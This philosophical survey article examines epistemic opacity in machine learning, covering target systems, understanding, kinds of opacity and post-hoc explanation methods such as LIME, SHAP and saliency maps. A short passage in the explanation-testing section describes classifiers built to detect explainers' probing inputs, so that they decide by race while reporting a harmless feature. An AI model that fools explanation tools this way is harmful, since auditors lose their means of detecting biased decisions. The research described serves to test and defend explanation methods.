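# Epistemic Opacity in Machine Learning and Whether Explainability Can Make Up for Not Knowing the Target System

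## Models, target systems and kinds of understanding

A process is epistemically opaque to a person who relies on it without knowing everything about it that matters for judging or understanding its results. Machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs derive their rules from data, has made such opacity common in science. A successful model may consist of millions of numbers that nobody chose and nobody can read as statements about the world. Scientists use such models to forecast the weather, predict the shapes of proteins and detect disease, sometimes with little idea of how the thing they are predicting works. Explainability research, also called explainable AI or XAI, supplies methods for describing what a trained model does, but many scientists who use these methods also hope to learn something about the weather, the protein or the disease.

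### Two ways to build a model

Most scientific models represent a selected part of the world, which philosophers call the model's target system, or target. Standard examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* include the Bohr model, whose target is the atom, and the Lotka–Volterra model, whose target is a population of predators and their prey. A target can also be a climate, a disease or the orbit of a planet.

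Meteorologists have traditionally forecast the weather from physics. They treat the atmosphere as a fluid and assume that it obeys the Navier–Stokes equations, which relate changes in a fluid's motion to pressure, viscosity and outside forces. Since no computer can follow the air at every point, they divide it into cells and calculate the state of each cell in short time steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) illustrates this procedure with a severe storm. Simplified formulas with adjustable numbers, called parameters, represent clouds and other processes too small for a cell. Scientists write the rest of the model themselves.

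Models can also predict the weather without most of the physics. Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?* describes 32 neural networks that Weyn and colleagues trained in 2021 to predict four weather variables, including the temperature two metres above the ground, on a grid covering the globe. The input was the same kind of data from two earlier moments, plus information on topography and sunlight. Almost no scientific knowledge about the weather went into the networks, yet their forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model, and later networks have beaten the conventional models.

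A neural network is a function with a great many parameters. It consists of layers, each of which forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives, puts every sum through a simple non-linear function and passes the results on. A deep network has many such layers between input and output. The weights are the parameters, written together as θ, and they usually start out random, so that the first forecasts are worthless. Training improves them. Engineers assemble a training set of past weather states *x*ᵢ, each paired with the state *y*ᵢ that really followed, and calculate a loss, a single number for how wrong the network's outputs are. A common choice is the average squared error over the *n* pairs, where *h* with parameters θ is the network:

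$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert h_\theta(x_i) - y_i\rVert^2$$

An optimisation procedure then changes the parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. A low loss on the training set proves little, because a large network can memorise the examples. Engineers therefore judge the network on a test set of data left out of training, such as the weather from other years.

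Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, hold that machine-learned models differ from classical ones only in size. Both are functions whose parameters are fixed by measurement, and even Newton's law of gravitation contains a constant that physicists had to measure. This seems right about their mathematical form, but the two kinds of model still differ in what their makers know about them. Meteorologists who run a simulation can name the Navier–Stokes equations as premises of their forecast, and, as Beisbart points out, the same equations help to explain how quite different systems behave. Nobody put a law of nature into the weather networks. They may contain one in some form, but people can train and run them without knowing whether they do.

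### The target, the learned model and the explanation

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, set the problem out with three letters. They write *f* for the target's true input-output relation, *h* for the trained model that approximates *f*, and *g* for an explanation that approximates *h*. The arrows below point from each approximation to what it approximates:

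*f* ← *h* ← *g*

In the weather case, *f* leads from the present state of the atmosphere to the state that follows. Nobody possesses *f* as a formula. What meteorologists have is a long but finite record of inputs and outcomes, and because the record leaves a great deal out, the same recorded input can precede different weather on different days. In such cases *f* is best thought of as giving probabilities. (The letters vary between authors: Beisbart, like Gambhir and colleagues, writes *f* for the trained model.)

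The explanation *g* is usually post-hoc, which means that a separate method produces it from *h* after training. It might be a score for each input, indicating how strongly the output depends on that input, or a simpler model that imitates *h* in a narrow range of cases. If such a method traces a weather network's forecast of a warm day in Bern mainly to yesterday's temperatures off the coast of Portugal, the explanation is primarily a claim about the network.

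Reliability is the match between the outcomes of *h* and *f*. A weather network is reliable if the temperatures it predicts are close to those thermometers later record, across the conditions in which people mean to use it. Faithfulness is the match between *g* and *h*. The explanation of the Bern forecast is faithful if the network's output depends mainly on those Portuguese temperatures. Both come in degrees, and Oh and Jin speak of models that are "reliable enough" and explanations that are "faithful enough" by the standards of the people who use them. Neither guarantees the other, because an explanation can be completely faithful to a model that forecasts badly, or misleading about one that forecasts well.

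Scientists often also want to know what Oh and Jin call the structure of the phenomenon: its causes, its mechanisms, and what would happen if something in it were different. A household barometer shows how structure differs from a predictable regularity. The needle tends to drop before a storm, so it is a decent predictor, but pushing it back up would not prevent the storm. A person could know this regularity without knowing what causes storms.

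In most of the literature, "explainability" covers any method for making a model's behaviour intelligible, which leaves open whether it can replace knowledge of the target. Gambhir and colleagues use the word more narrowly. For them, interpretability concerns the inner workings of a model, and explainability concerns whether scientists can map those workings onto existing knowledge of the field. In this narrower sense, a model is explainable only to people who already know something about the target, so explainability could hardly replace such knowledge.

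### Understanding a model and understanding with a model

Understanding a model is different from understanding the world through it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) follows the philosopher John Greco in distinguishing the object of understanding from its vehicle. When a driver checks the fuel gauge to learn about the fuel, the fuel is the object and the gauge is the vehicle. If the driver asks how the gauge works, the gauge becomes the object. When scientists use a network to learn about the weather, *h* is meant to be the vehicle. When they apply a post-hoc method to the network, *h* becomes the object and *g* the vehicle, so they can learn about the weather only through two representations.

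Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, puts the same distinction in terms of aims. The proximate aim of explaining a model is to understand some aspect of the model. The ultimate aim depends on the setting. In a hospital it may be to get patients to accept the most reliable treatment available, and after an automated hiring decision it may be to find out who is responsible. In science outside computer science, Boge argues, the ultimate aim is to understand the phenomenon. If so, a post-hoc explanation that is good enough for a hospital could still be inadequate for a scientist.

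Philosophers also distinguish kinds of understanding by what a person has grasped. One kind is explanatory understanding, which means understanding why something is the case. The stock example is a house that burned down because of faulty wiring. An owner who grasps that the wiring caused the fire understands why the house burned down. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* follows the philosopher Duncan Pritchard in holding that an owner who blames an arsonist lacks this understanding, however convincing the story.

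Accounts of explanatory understanding differ in detail, and Beisbart has condensed several of them into a set of conditions that most of their defenders could accept:

- The person has an explanation. Beisbart treats this as an argument that leads to a statement of the thing explained, contains nothing irrelevant, and does some explanatory work, for instance by citing a law, a cause or a mechanism.
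- The explanation is correct, or at least fits the facts in its central respects. Idealisation is allowed.
- The person accepts the explanation.
- The person can reason with it. The owner of the burned house should be able to infer that with sound wiring the house would probably still be standing.
- The person is justified in accepting it.

The last condition is the least settled. Suppose that all but one of the neighbours would tell the owner a plausible falsehood about the fire, and the owner happens to ask the one who tells the truth. Pritchard and Alison Hills hold that the owner can then understand why the house burned down without knowing why, because a belief that could so easily have been false is not knowledge. Other philosophers think understanding requires everything that knowledge does. Beisbart grants that accounts of understanding rarely mention justification, but finds it natural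 to require it. Requiring justification sets a higher standard than applies when scientists use a network only to help them discover new ideas, a use Beisbart regards as uncontroversial.

Objectual understanding is understanding of a subject matter, such as politics, the American Civil War or the climate. It consists in grasping how the parts of the subject are connected. Jonathan Kvanvig, whose account Beisbart follows, allows many sorts of connection. One thing may explain another, follow logically from it, be evidence for it, or merely tend to occur with it. For example, a commuter who has used the same railway line for ten years may know that the early train runs late in wet weather, that a late early train means a crowded second one, and that trouble at one junction spreads to the whole line by nine o'clock. The commuter then has some understanding of the railway, though they may be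 unable to say why rain delays the trains. Explanatory connections would add to this understanding, but a modest degree of objectual understanding is possible without any, which makes it much easier to get from a predictive model.

### Possible and actual explanations

A how-possibly explanation describes something that could produce a phenomenon, and a how-actually explanation describes what does produce it. If a damp patch appears on a ceiling, a leaking pipe is a how-possibly explanation because it would account for the patch. If a plumber then opens the ceiling and finds the pipe dry and a roof tile missing, the missing tile belongs in the how-actually explanation. A leaking pipe is still something that could have caused the patch, although it did not.

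The best-known scientific example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which Sullivan discusses at length in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*. Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard to represent people of two races. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. When no more moves are required, the board is segregated, even though a coin stays put when as few as 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. So segregation could arise from fairly mild individual preferences, with no institution enforcing it.

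The checkerboard cannot show whether segregation arose that way in any real city. Showing that requires evidence that such preferences drive people's moves, and researchers produced only limited evidence of this, many years later. Sullivan argues that until then the model could not explain actual segregation, because evidence linking it to its target was missing. Sullivan calls this lack of evidence link uncertainty. The model itself was easy to understand, since Schelling's rule fits in a sentence and anyone with a board and some coins can watch it operate. It is therefore possible to understand a model completely without knowing whether it describes the world.

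### Opacity, and the question it raises

With a deep network, it is also unclear how the model works. Humphreys (2008) gave the usual definition of opacity in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, with simulations in mind. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time *t* just when X does not know, at *t*, all of the process's epistemically relevant elements.

This makes opacity a relation between a process, a person and a time, so a claim that a model is opaque is incomplete unless it says to whom. A forecaster who only reads the output of a weather simulation may know nothing of the equations that its programmers know well. Which elements count as relevant can also vary from person to person. Humphreys gives the example of a step in a mathematical proof, which one reader needs as part of the justification and another finds too trivial to count. Opacity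 can also change over time as knowledge grows. Humphreys observes that if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that only a computer can now handle step by step, the opacity from those calculations would disappear.

Whether a model counts as opaque depends largely on what "epistemically relevant" means. The philosopher Juan Durán suggests reading it as whatever bears on the justification of the results. Extensive testing might then be enough to justify relying on a network's output, regardless of what happens inside it. Boge thinks this is too narrow and also includes the elements that a person needs in order to understand the model. Opacity differs from secrecy on both readings. Unless a company keeps its code secret, anyone with enough patience can look up a network's algorithm and print all its parameters, but they might still be unable to say what those numbers jointly do.

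Meteorologists can use physics to explain why the weather behaves as it does, but medical researchers often have no comparable theory. Sullivan describes the "deep patient" model, a network that uses large quantities of patients' medical data to predict who will later fall ill, and that performs well for schizophrenia and severe diabetes, among other conditions. It is more accurate than competing models, but its designers cannot fully explain how it arrives at a prediction. Researchers also understand little about what causes schizophrenia. They have records of who fell ill, so they know some of the outcomes of *f* but little of the structure behind them. Their model *h* predicts those outcomes well but is opaque to them. A post-hoc method can give them *g*, and if *g* is faithful, they can learn something about *h* from it. Can they also use it to learn what they don't know about *f*?

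## Why learned models are opaque in a different way from simulations

Philosophers worried about the opacity of simulations well before deep learning became common. Humphreys called simulations opaque even though people wrote every line of them and can reread the code. His reason was that simulations take too many steps, too quickly, for anyone to follow the route from input to output.

Creel replies in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that speed doesn't make a computation opaque. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer finishes before anyone could follow it, but a programmer can check it afterwards from the code and the logs. Size is a harder problem, because checking every step of a long program could take more than a lifetime, and Creel doubts that checking them all would be enough to understand how they combine to produce the result.

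Humphreys also distinguished opacity that a person could remove from essential opacity, where the person's nature makes it impossible to know all of a process's epistemically relevant elements. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik 2019) interprets this as a practical impossibility that depends on limited time, money and computing power. If so, better techniques could make some essentially opaque processes knowable.

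Boge and Grünke, in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, add a stricter notion, fundamental opacity, which would affect any agent whatever. Let *i* be a piece of information about a process *p*. Write *R*(*i*, *X*, *t*) if *i* is epistemically relevant to agent *X* at time *t*, *K*(*X*, *i*, *t*) if *X* knows it then, and *N*(*X*, *t*) = *n* if *X* has nature *n*. Slightly simplified, their definitions of ordinary, essential and fundamental opacity are:

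$$O(p,X,t) \leftrightarrow \exists i\,[R(i,X,t)\wedge\neg K(X,i,t)]$$

$$O_e(p,X) \leftrightarrow \forall t\,\exists i\,[N(X,t)=n \rightarrow (R(i,X,t)\wedge\neg K(X,i,t))]$$

$$O_f(p) \leftrightarrow \forall X\,\forall t\,\exists i\,[R(i,X,t)\wedge\neg K(X,i,t)]$$

Their test case is Laplace's demon, an imaginary intelligence that calculates as we do but without our limits. A simulation is an algorithm that the demon could work through step by step, so the simulation's opacity is not fundamental.

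Humans can sometimes understand a fair amount of a complex simulation too. Boge and Grünke's example is the simulation software of ATLAS, one of the experiments at the Large Hadron Collider. One part simulates a collision of protons and the particles it produces, and another simulates how those particles interact with the detector. The full simulation can involve around a million lines of code, and perhaps a hundred million after translation into machine instructions. Physicists have to choose between rival sub-models, some of which are little more than curves fitted to data. But they also document the code, test its parts separately and together, and correct for known clashes. For instance, two parts of the program can generate the same final state, which would count it twice, so a further procedure rejects some of the overlapping events.

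Climate models are less transparent. Creel describes how they are built up piece by piece and accumulate "kludges", local fixes that make the program work but have no theoretical motivation. With enough kludges, even the programmers may no longer know exactly what algorithm they have.

### What the symbols stand for

The ATLAS physicists could deal with double counting because each part of the program derives from a model of something in the collision. Developers of machine learning models have much less of this help. As Zednik notes, they choose the kind of network, the learning algorithm and the data, but they do not typically decide the parameter values.

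Boge brings out the difference by comparing a textbook equation with a small network. The equation describes a damped oscillator, such as a weight bobbing on a spring and gradually coming to rest:

$$\frac{d^2X}{dt^2} + \gamma\,\frac{dX}{dt} + \omega^2 X = 0$$

Here *X* is the weight's distance from its resting position, γ reflects the friction, and ω fixes how fast the weight would bob without friction. The same equation can approximately describe a chemical concentration or an animal population that fluctuates around a baseline. In each case γ and ω represent properties of the system, though the properties differ from one system to another. For example, an experimenter who lowers the spring into oil can expect γ to go up.

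The network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

$$y(x) = w\cdot\max\{Wx+b,\,0\}+c$$

*W* and *w* contain the weights, *b* and *c* are constants called biases, and the max function replaces negative numbers with zero. Training can find values for which the output is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. This function is called "exclusive or", and one solution is:

$$y = \max\{x_1+x_2,\,0\} - 2\max\{x_1+x_2-1,\,0\}$$

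If the inputs are the two switches of a staircase light, the output can indicate whether the lamp is on. If they are the truth values of two statements, the output indicates whether exactly one statement is true. The −2 has no meaning of its own in either case. Someone could change it to −0.2 and multiply everything inside the second max by ten without changing any output or anything on the staircase. Boge concludes that a learned model's interpretation comes entirely from what people take its inputs and outputs to mean.

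This may seem too strong, because the hidden units in such a small network do have readable roles. The first counts the inputs that are 1, and the second responds only when both inputs are 1. Researchers have also found units in image networks that respond to edges or hues. Boge accepts such findings, but thinks the interpreter supplies the meaning, and that talk of a model inside the network is a metaphor for what people can construct by interpreting it. Whether or not Boge is right, a correct account of the hidden units would not describe the staircase's wiring, because an ordinary two-way lighting circuit has no component that counts switches.

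The contrast with simulations is not absolute. Simulations can contain assumptions that their authors know to be false. Meteorologists, for example, kept an early simulation of the global atmosphere stable with a technique that conserves kinetic energy, although friction in the real atmosphere turns some of it into heat. But they knew which assumption was false and why they had made it. Conversely, engineers can build physical knowledge into a network's training, but the network is then no longer generic. In a generic network, knowledge of the target enters only through the data and the meanings of the inputs and outputs.

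### Not knowing what the computation does

Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that people apply "opacity" sometimes to a computation and sometimes to the model it belongs to. Creel's classification mainly concerns computation. Functional transparency means knowing the algorithm that a program carries out, structural transparency means knowing how the code realises that algorithm, and run transparency means knowing about one particular execution, including the hardware and the input data.

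A person can know which function a program is meant to compute without knowing whether the code is correct or whether a particular run went as it should. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey knew which cosmological function they wanted to compute, and they computed it with two standard software packages. Comparing the results exposed coding errors that other cosmologists had not noticed. A run can also go wrong when the code is correct, as when cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope and corrupt its data.

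The algorithm that trains a neural network is different from the algorithm the network learns. Engineers usually know the training algorithm well, but Creel points out that they can trace every step of a small trained network and still lack functional transparency of the learned algorithm.

Anders Søgaard, who works on language technology and philosophy, names the two halves of this problem. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it produces a given output from a given input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how its parameters resulted from the training data. To find the causes of opacity, Søgaard starts with a model that people understand, such as a small decision tree (a series of if–then questions), and adds properties of deep networks one at a time.

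Most of the properties usually blamed for opacity do not make a model opaque on their own. People can still follow a small tree that is non-linear, uses continuous quantities such as height and age, or contains an intermediate variable. Søgaard counts a tree with millions of branches as inference-opaque because of its size, but it need not be training-opaque, since anyone can recalculate a given branch from the training data. Training-opacity arises when the result depends on the order in which the examples arrive, as it does for most networks. Even a network with two parameters can therefore be training-opaque.

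*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, June 2026) analyzes training in more detail. Stein and Raidl use "learning opacity" to mean a lack of understanding of how a network's weights evolve during training and of accompanying phenomena, such as fast convergence or none at all. They compare training with complex systems in nature and argue that both have three features that make them hard to understand.

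One is sensitivity to the starting point. In nature, a tiny difference at the beginning can grow into a large one. Stein and Raidl illustrate this with the logistic map, an equation from population biology:

$$x_{n+1} = r\,x_n(1-x_n)$$

With *r* = 4, a starting value of 0.51 leads to about 0.53 after ten steps, whereas 0.52 leads to about 0.996. For networks, the strategy for drawing the random initial weights matters more than their exact values. In one cited experiment, two strategies used the same probability distribution and differed only in a parameter, but the network learned with one and failed to converge with the other. In another, the choice of strategy changed the test error by up to about 12 percentage points.

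Training also involves feedback. In its simplest form, each step changes a weight *w*ᵢ according to the slope of the loss *L*, scaled by a small number ε:

$$w_i^{(n+1)} = w_i^{(n)} - \epsilon\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}\big(w^{(n)}\big)$$

The slope depends on all the current weights, so every weight can influence how the others change next. Stein and Raidl suggest this may be why researchers struggle to find a tractable theory of training in realistic networks and rely instead on experiments, which involve the usual difficulties of statistical inference.

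Finally, training is sensitive to the data and their order. In one experiment they report, researchers altered a single training image too slightly for anyone to see. After training on the altered set, the network changed its predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

Researchers have complete access to all of this, and they know the exact rule by which the weights change, which scientists almost never know for a natural system. Stein and Raidl therefore seem right that missing access does not explain learning opacity. They also deny that it comes from cognitive limits, and add that some of it may be irreducible because removing the three features would change how networks learn. The denial is harder to accept, because much of their evidence is that practitioners cannot foresee the effects of their choices without running the training, and Laplace's demon could run it in its head. The three features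 may well be permanent, but how much opacity they cause still depends on the observer's cognitive abilities.

### Not knowing what the network has found

A physicist who uses a network to search for new particles may not care much how its weights came about. Boge and Grünke discuss a test in which Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson trained several kinds of classifier to tell simulated collisions involving hypothetical heavy Higgs bosons from ordinary ones. Some inputs were low-level features, which come more or less directly from the detector. Others were high-level features, such as the mass of a particle that had already decayed, which physicists calculate from the low-level ones with formulas they understand. Deep networks given only the low-level features did better than shallow networks and decision-tree methods given both kinds, so they had apparently extracted the useful combinations themselves.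 A deep network with five hidden layers of 300 units each has over two trillion paths through those layers, so nobody could realistically find the combinations by reading the weights.

Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek tried to find out what a network uses in another simulated search, this one for a new boson that decays into an electron and a positron. They chose a physical quantity and reweighted the events to flatten its distribution, which removed the information it carried. They called this "planing", after the woodworking tool. If a network then performs worse, it was probably using that quantity or something closely related to it.

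In one version of the search, the network did no better than guessing once the physicists planed away the mass reconstructed from the two particles. It scored 0.5, where 1 is perfect. In a second version, in which the boson interacted only with left-handed particles, the score stayed above 0.6 until the physicists also planed away a quantity that reflects the angles at which the particles fly off. It then fell to about 0.5. So the network had been using mass in the first version, and both mass and angle in the second. The physicists had a good idea of which quantities to try because they knew the model behind the simulated data.

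With real data from an unexplored range of energies, physicists might not know which quantities to plane. Even if they found the right ones, many physical theories could fit the result. Boge and Grünke call this remaining ignorance model-opacity, "the opacity of the underlying physics". Laplace's demon could retrace the training of any network, but Boge and Grünke know of no algorithm that leads from a network's output to the right theory. They speculate that model-opacity might therefore be fundamental, though their argument shows only that nobody has such an algorithm, not that none could exist. Grünke (2022), in *Computer-Based Methods of Knowledge Generation in Science*, also allows that model-opacity might be fundamental, but holds that opacity is no obstacle in principle to gaining knowledge from simulations.

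It is also doubtful that model-opacity is opacity in Humphreys's sense. Humphreys defined opacity for a process, which in these debates is a computation, whereas model-opacity is ignorance of the target. Boge's later distinction between how-opacity and what-opacity avoids this problem. How-opacity concerns how a network changes in response to data, and what-opacity concerns what it is about the data that makes the network succeed. Both belong to the same learning process, and neither requires anyone to know the mechanisms that produced the data.

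Boge argues that the two are independent because researchers can investigate one while holding the other fixed. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, for instance, measured how much information each layer of a network carries about its input and about the correct output. In the networks they trained, the layers first gained information about the output and then, over a much longer period, lost information about the input. Later work found that this pattern depends on the network's non-linear function, but the study was still about how networks learn. Its inputs were abstract patterns of dots on a sphere, and it did not matter what they stood for. Planing, by contrast, varies physical quantities without examining the network's interior.

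The table sets the different notions side by side.

| Kind of opacity | What people do not know | Bearing on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Functional, structural and run opacity (Creel) | The algorithm, how the code realises it, or what happened in a particular run | None for the first two; run transparency includes knowing how the input data came about |
| How-opacity (Boge), training-opacity (Søgaard), learning opacity (Stein and Raidl) | How training produces the final parameters, or how the weights behave along the way | None |
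| Inference-opacity (Søgaard) | Why the trained model gives a certain output for a certain input | None directly |
| What-opacity (Boge) | Which features of the data the model exploits | Indirect, since those features may be traces of the target's structure |
| Model-opacity (Boge and Grünke) | Which theory explains the patterns in the data | It is ignorance of the target itself |

### Is what-opacity unique to deep networks?

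Boge argues that AI systems are opaque in a way that even highly complex simulations are not. On this view, a simulation's algorithm contains everything that makes certain starting values lead to certain results, and people wrote it based on some conception of the target. A deep network extracts its decisive features from the data, and nobody has to know beforehand what they are. Boge also argues from this that networks could produce discoveries that scientists struggle to understand.

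Søgaard objects that nothing about the opacity of deep networks is unique to them. Other learning methods also produce large models that depend on the order of the data and contain parameters without a fixed meaning. People commonly call some of these methods inference-opaque too, including support vector machines, an older technique that can separate classes by drawing a boundary in a transformed version of the data. But Søgaard concedes that what-opacity must differ subtly from inference-opacity if Boge is right, and does not try to say how. The objection therefore does not fully answer Boge's claim.

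The contrast with simulations survives the objection with a fairly easy repair, which is to apply it to learning from data in general, though it matters most for deep networks. Suppose physicists train a support vector machine on low-level collision data and it picks out the interesting events better than chance. They might still be unable to say which features of the data it relies on, and that would be what-opacity without a deep network. The experiment by Baldi and colleagues suggests that deep networks are better at extracting such features from raw data, since the other methods depended more on quantities that physicists had prepared for them, but this seems to be a difference of degree.

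Model-opacity is not new at all, as Boge and Grünke themselves point out. In 1885 Johann Balmer found a formula for the wavelengths λ of certain lines in the spectrum of hydrogen, in which *B* is a constant and *n* is a whole number greater than 2:

$$\lambda = B\,\frac{n^2}{n^2-4}$$

Balmer could not explain why hydrogen emits light at these wavelengths, and nobody could until Niels Bohr proposed his model of the atom in 1913. Balmer's formula had no what-opacity, because it fits on one line and anyone can see what the wavelengths depend on. Medical researchers who found out exactly which features of a patient's record the deep patient network uses to predict schizophrenia would be in roughly Balmer's position. They could state the regularity clearly but would still have to find out what produces it.

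## How post-hoc explanations are made and how well they describe the model

Medical researchers would need a post-hoc method to find out which parts of a patient's record the deep patient network relies on. Most of these methods score how much each input mattered to a single prediction. They define "mattered" differently, so two methods can give different scores for the same prediction even if neither contains a mistake. Researchers use other methods to investigate what a network's internal parts do.

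### Scoring the inputs

The simplest score is a slope. Suppose an image network gives the picture *x* a score *h*_c(*x*) for a class *c*, such as "dog". The gradient saliency of pixel *x*ᵢ is:

$$M_i(x)=\left|\frac{\partial h_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

A pixel's slope is how quickly the dog score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Engineers also calculate slopes to train a network, but for its weights rather than the pixels. They usually display the pixel slopes as a saliency map, a picture that is bright wherever the score is sensitive to the pixels.

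Slopes can mislead when an input has already had its full effect. Take a model with a single input, *h*(*x*) = 1 − max{1 − *x*, 0}. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the slope is zero, so the only input gets a saliency of zero, although the output would have been 0 without it. A method called integrated gradients fixes this by adding up the slopes on the way from a baseline *x̄*, such as a black image, to the actual input:

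$$IG_i(x)=(x_i-\bar{x}_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial h\big(\bar{x}+\alpha(x-\bar{x})\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the input in the example now gets a score of 1. But somebody has to choose the baseline. If the baseline is a black image, every black pixel gets a score of zero, even in a picture of a black dog.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, needs no slopes and no access to the network's interior. For an image, the program divides the picture into patches and makes many copies with some patches greyed out at random. It runs the network on every copy and then fits a simple linear model *g* to the network's answers, giving the most weight to copies that resemble the original:

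$$\hat{g}=\arg\min_{g}\;\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(h(z)-g(z)\big)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad g(z)=w_0+\sum_j w_j z_j$$

Here *z* is a copy, *z*ⱼ is 1 if patch *j* is visible and 0 if it is grey, π measures how closely the copy resembles the original, and Ω is a penalty for using many patches. The weights *w*ⱼ are the explanation. A simple model used to approximate a complicated one is called a surrogate, and LIME's surrogate is local because it only has to approximate the network near one input.

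Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME's explanations help people notice a bad model. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, deliberately using pictures in which only the wolves stood in snow. LIME highlighted the snow. Before seeing the explanations, 12 of 27 students with some training in machine learning mentioned snow as a feature the classifier might be using, and 25 did afterwards.

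SHAP, published by Lundberg and Lee in 2017, borrows a rule from game theory. Lloyd Shapley had worked out how to divide a payoff fairly among players who contribute to it together. In SHAP the features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. Let *v*(*S*) be the model's average output when the features in the set *S* have their actual values and the others vary. Feature *i*, one of *n* features in the set *N*, then receives:

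$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the difference that learning feature *i* makes when the features in *S* are already known, and the fraction averages this difference over all the orders in which someone could learn the features. (How the unknown features should vary is a further choice, which matters when features depend on one another.)

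The small network for the staircase light makes an easy example. One switch is up and the other is down, so the output is 1, for "on". If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, the average output is ½. Learning the position of one switch leaves the average at ½, and learning the second raises it to 1. Each switch comes first in one order and second in the other, so each gets half of 0 plus half of ½, which is ¼. Together the scores make up the gap between the actual output and the average output. This always holds for Shapley values, and it is called completeness:

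$$\sum_{i}\phi_i=h(x)-\mathbb{E}[h(X)]$$

With 20 features there are over a million sets *S*, so the software usually estimates the scores from a sample.

### Testing the scores

Nobody has a list of correct scores to compare with, so researchers have had to test these methods indirectly. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that if a map describes what a network has learned, it should at least look different once that learning is gone. In one test they replaced a trained image network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, beginning at the output. In another they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than guessing on new images.

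Plain gradient maps passed the tests. Guided backpropagation, which produces sharper maps by discarding negative signals as they pass back through the network, failed because randomizing the upper layers barely changed how its maps looked. The maps had probably seemed convincing because they traced the outline of the object, but an edge detector can do that without any training. The tests can only rule a method out, since a map might change with the weights and still be wrong about which pixels the network uses.

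Krishna and colleagues compared methods with one another in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They applied six methods, including LIME, SHAP and several based on gradients, to models for tables, text and images. One of their measures was the share of features that two methods have in common among their top *k*:

$$\text{agreement}(a,b)=\frac{|T_k(a)\cap T_k(b)|}{k}$$

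They also checked whether the methods ranked these features in the same order and gave them the same sign. The methods often disagreed, and 21 of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had encountered such disagreements in their own work. People tended to settle them with rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method. Some disagreement is harmless, since a slope and a Shapley value are answers to different questions. It becomes a problem when a user wants "the" reason for a prediction without a particular question in mind.

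LIME and SHAP are also vulnerable because they query the model with artificial inputs. Slack and colleagues exploited this in 2020 by building classifiers that detect such inputs. Such a classifier can use race to decide real cases and a harmless feature to decide artificial ones, so the explanation lists only the harmless feature. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, distinguishes intentional deception like this from unintentional deception, which can result from a method's limitations or from human biases. Even without an attacker, LIME's scores could be misleading if a network treats half-grey pictures differently from ordinary ones.

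Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). Suppose someone sees only the scores for an input and has to infer how the model behaves nearby, for example whether its output would rise if a certain feature increased. Let sensitivity be the chance of detecting this behaviour in a model that has it, and specificity the chance of ruling it out in a model that lacks it, each in the worst case. Then:

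$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

Tossing a coin achieves exactly 1. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear if its scores for a sum of models equal the sum of its scores for each model. The theorem also assumes that the possible models are varied enough to behave one way near the input and quite differently elsewhere, as neural networks can.

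The reason is easiest to see with a single feature, where completeness forces the score to equal *h*(*x*) minus the average output. This difference is the same whether the output is rising or falling at *x*. The staircase shows the same thing with two features. Suppose a second model outputs 1 in the present position, ½ if someone flips only one switch, and 0 if someone flips both. Its Shapley values are ¼ and ¼, the same as the original network's, but the original network still outputs 1 if someone flips both switches.

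The theorem is about the worst case, so SHAP may still do well on the networks people train. It also doesn't cover plain gradients, which by definition describe the effect of very small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then testing the model directly. With the staircase, that would mean flipping both switches and looking at the output.

Even accurate scores may not help people much. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, cites an experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues in which saliency maps gave participants very limited help in predicting a network's output for new images. Páez thinks this is because such methods identify relevant features but don't show how those features are connected.

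### Looking inside the network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability also experiment on a network's interior by changing a part and observing the effect on the output. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define the field as the search for causal, falsifiable explanations of a model. They think a trained network contains implicit explanations that people can extract, and argue that faithfulness to the model is therefore well defined.

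A common unit of analysis is the circuit, a group of connected units that together do an identifiable job. To find one, researchers first collect the inputs that activate a unit most strongly. They then read off from the weights which earlier units drive it and which later units use its output. In the image network InceptionV1, for instance, a unit that responds to cars receives strong input from units that respond to windows, in the upper part of its field of view, and from units that respond to wheels, in the lower part. This suggests a hypothesis about how the network detects cars, which researchers can test by ablation. They set the activation *a*ⱼ of a unit to zero and measure how much the loss *L* rises:

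$$\Delta_j(x)=L\big(h_{a_j=0}(x)\big)-L\big(h(x)\big)$$

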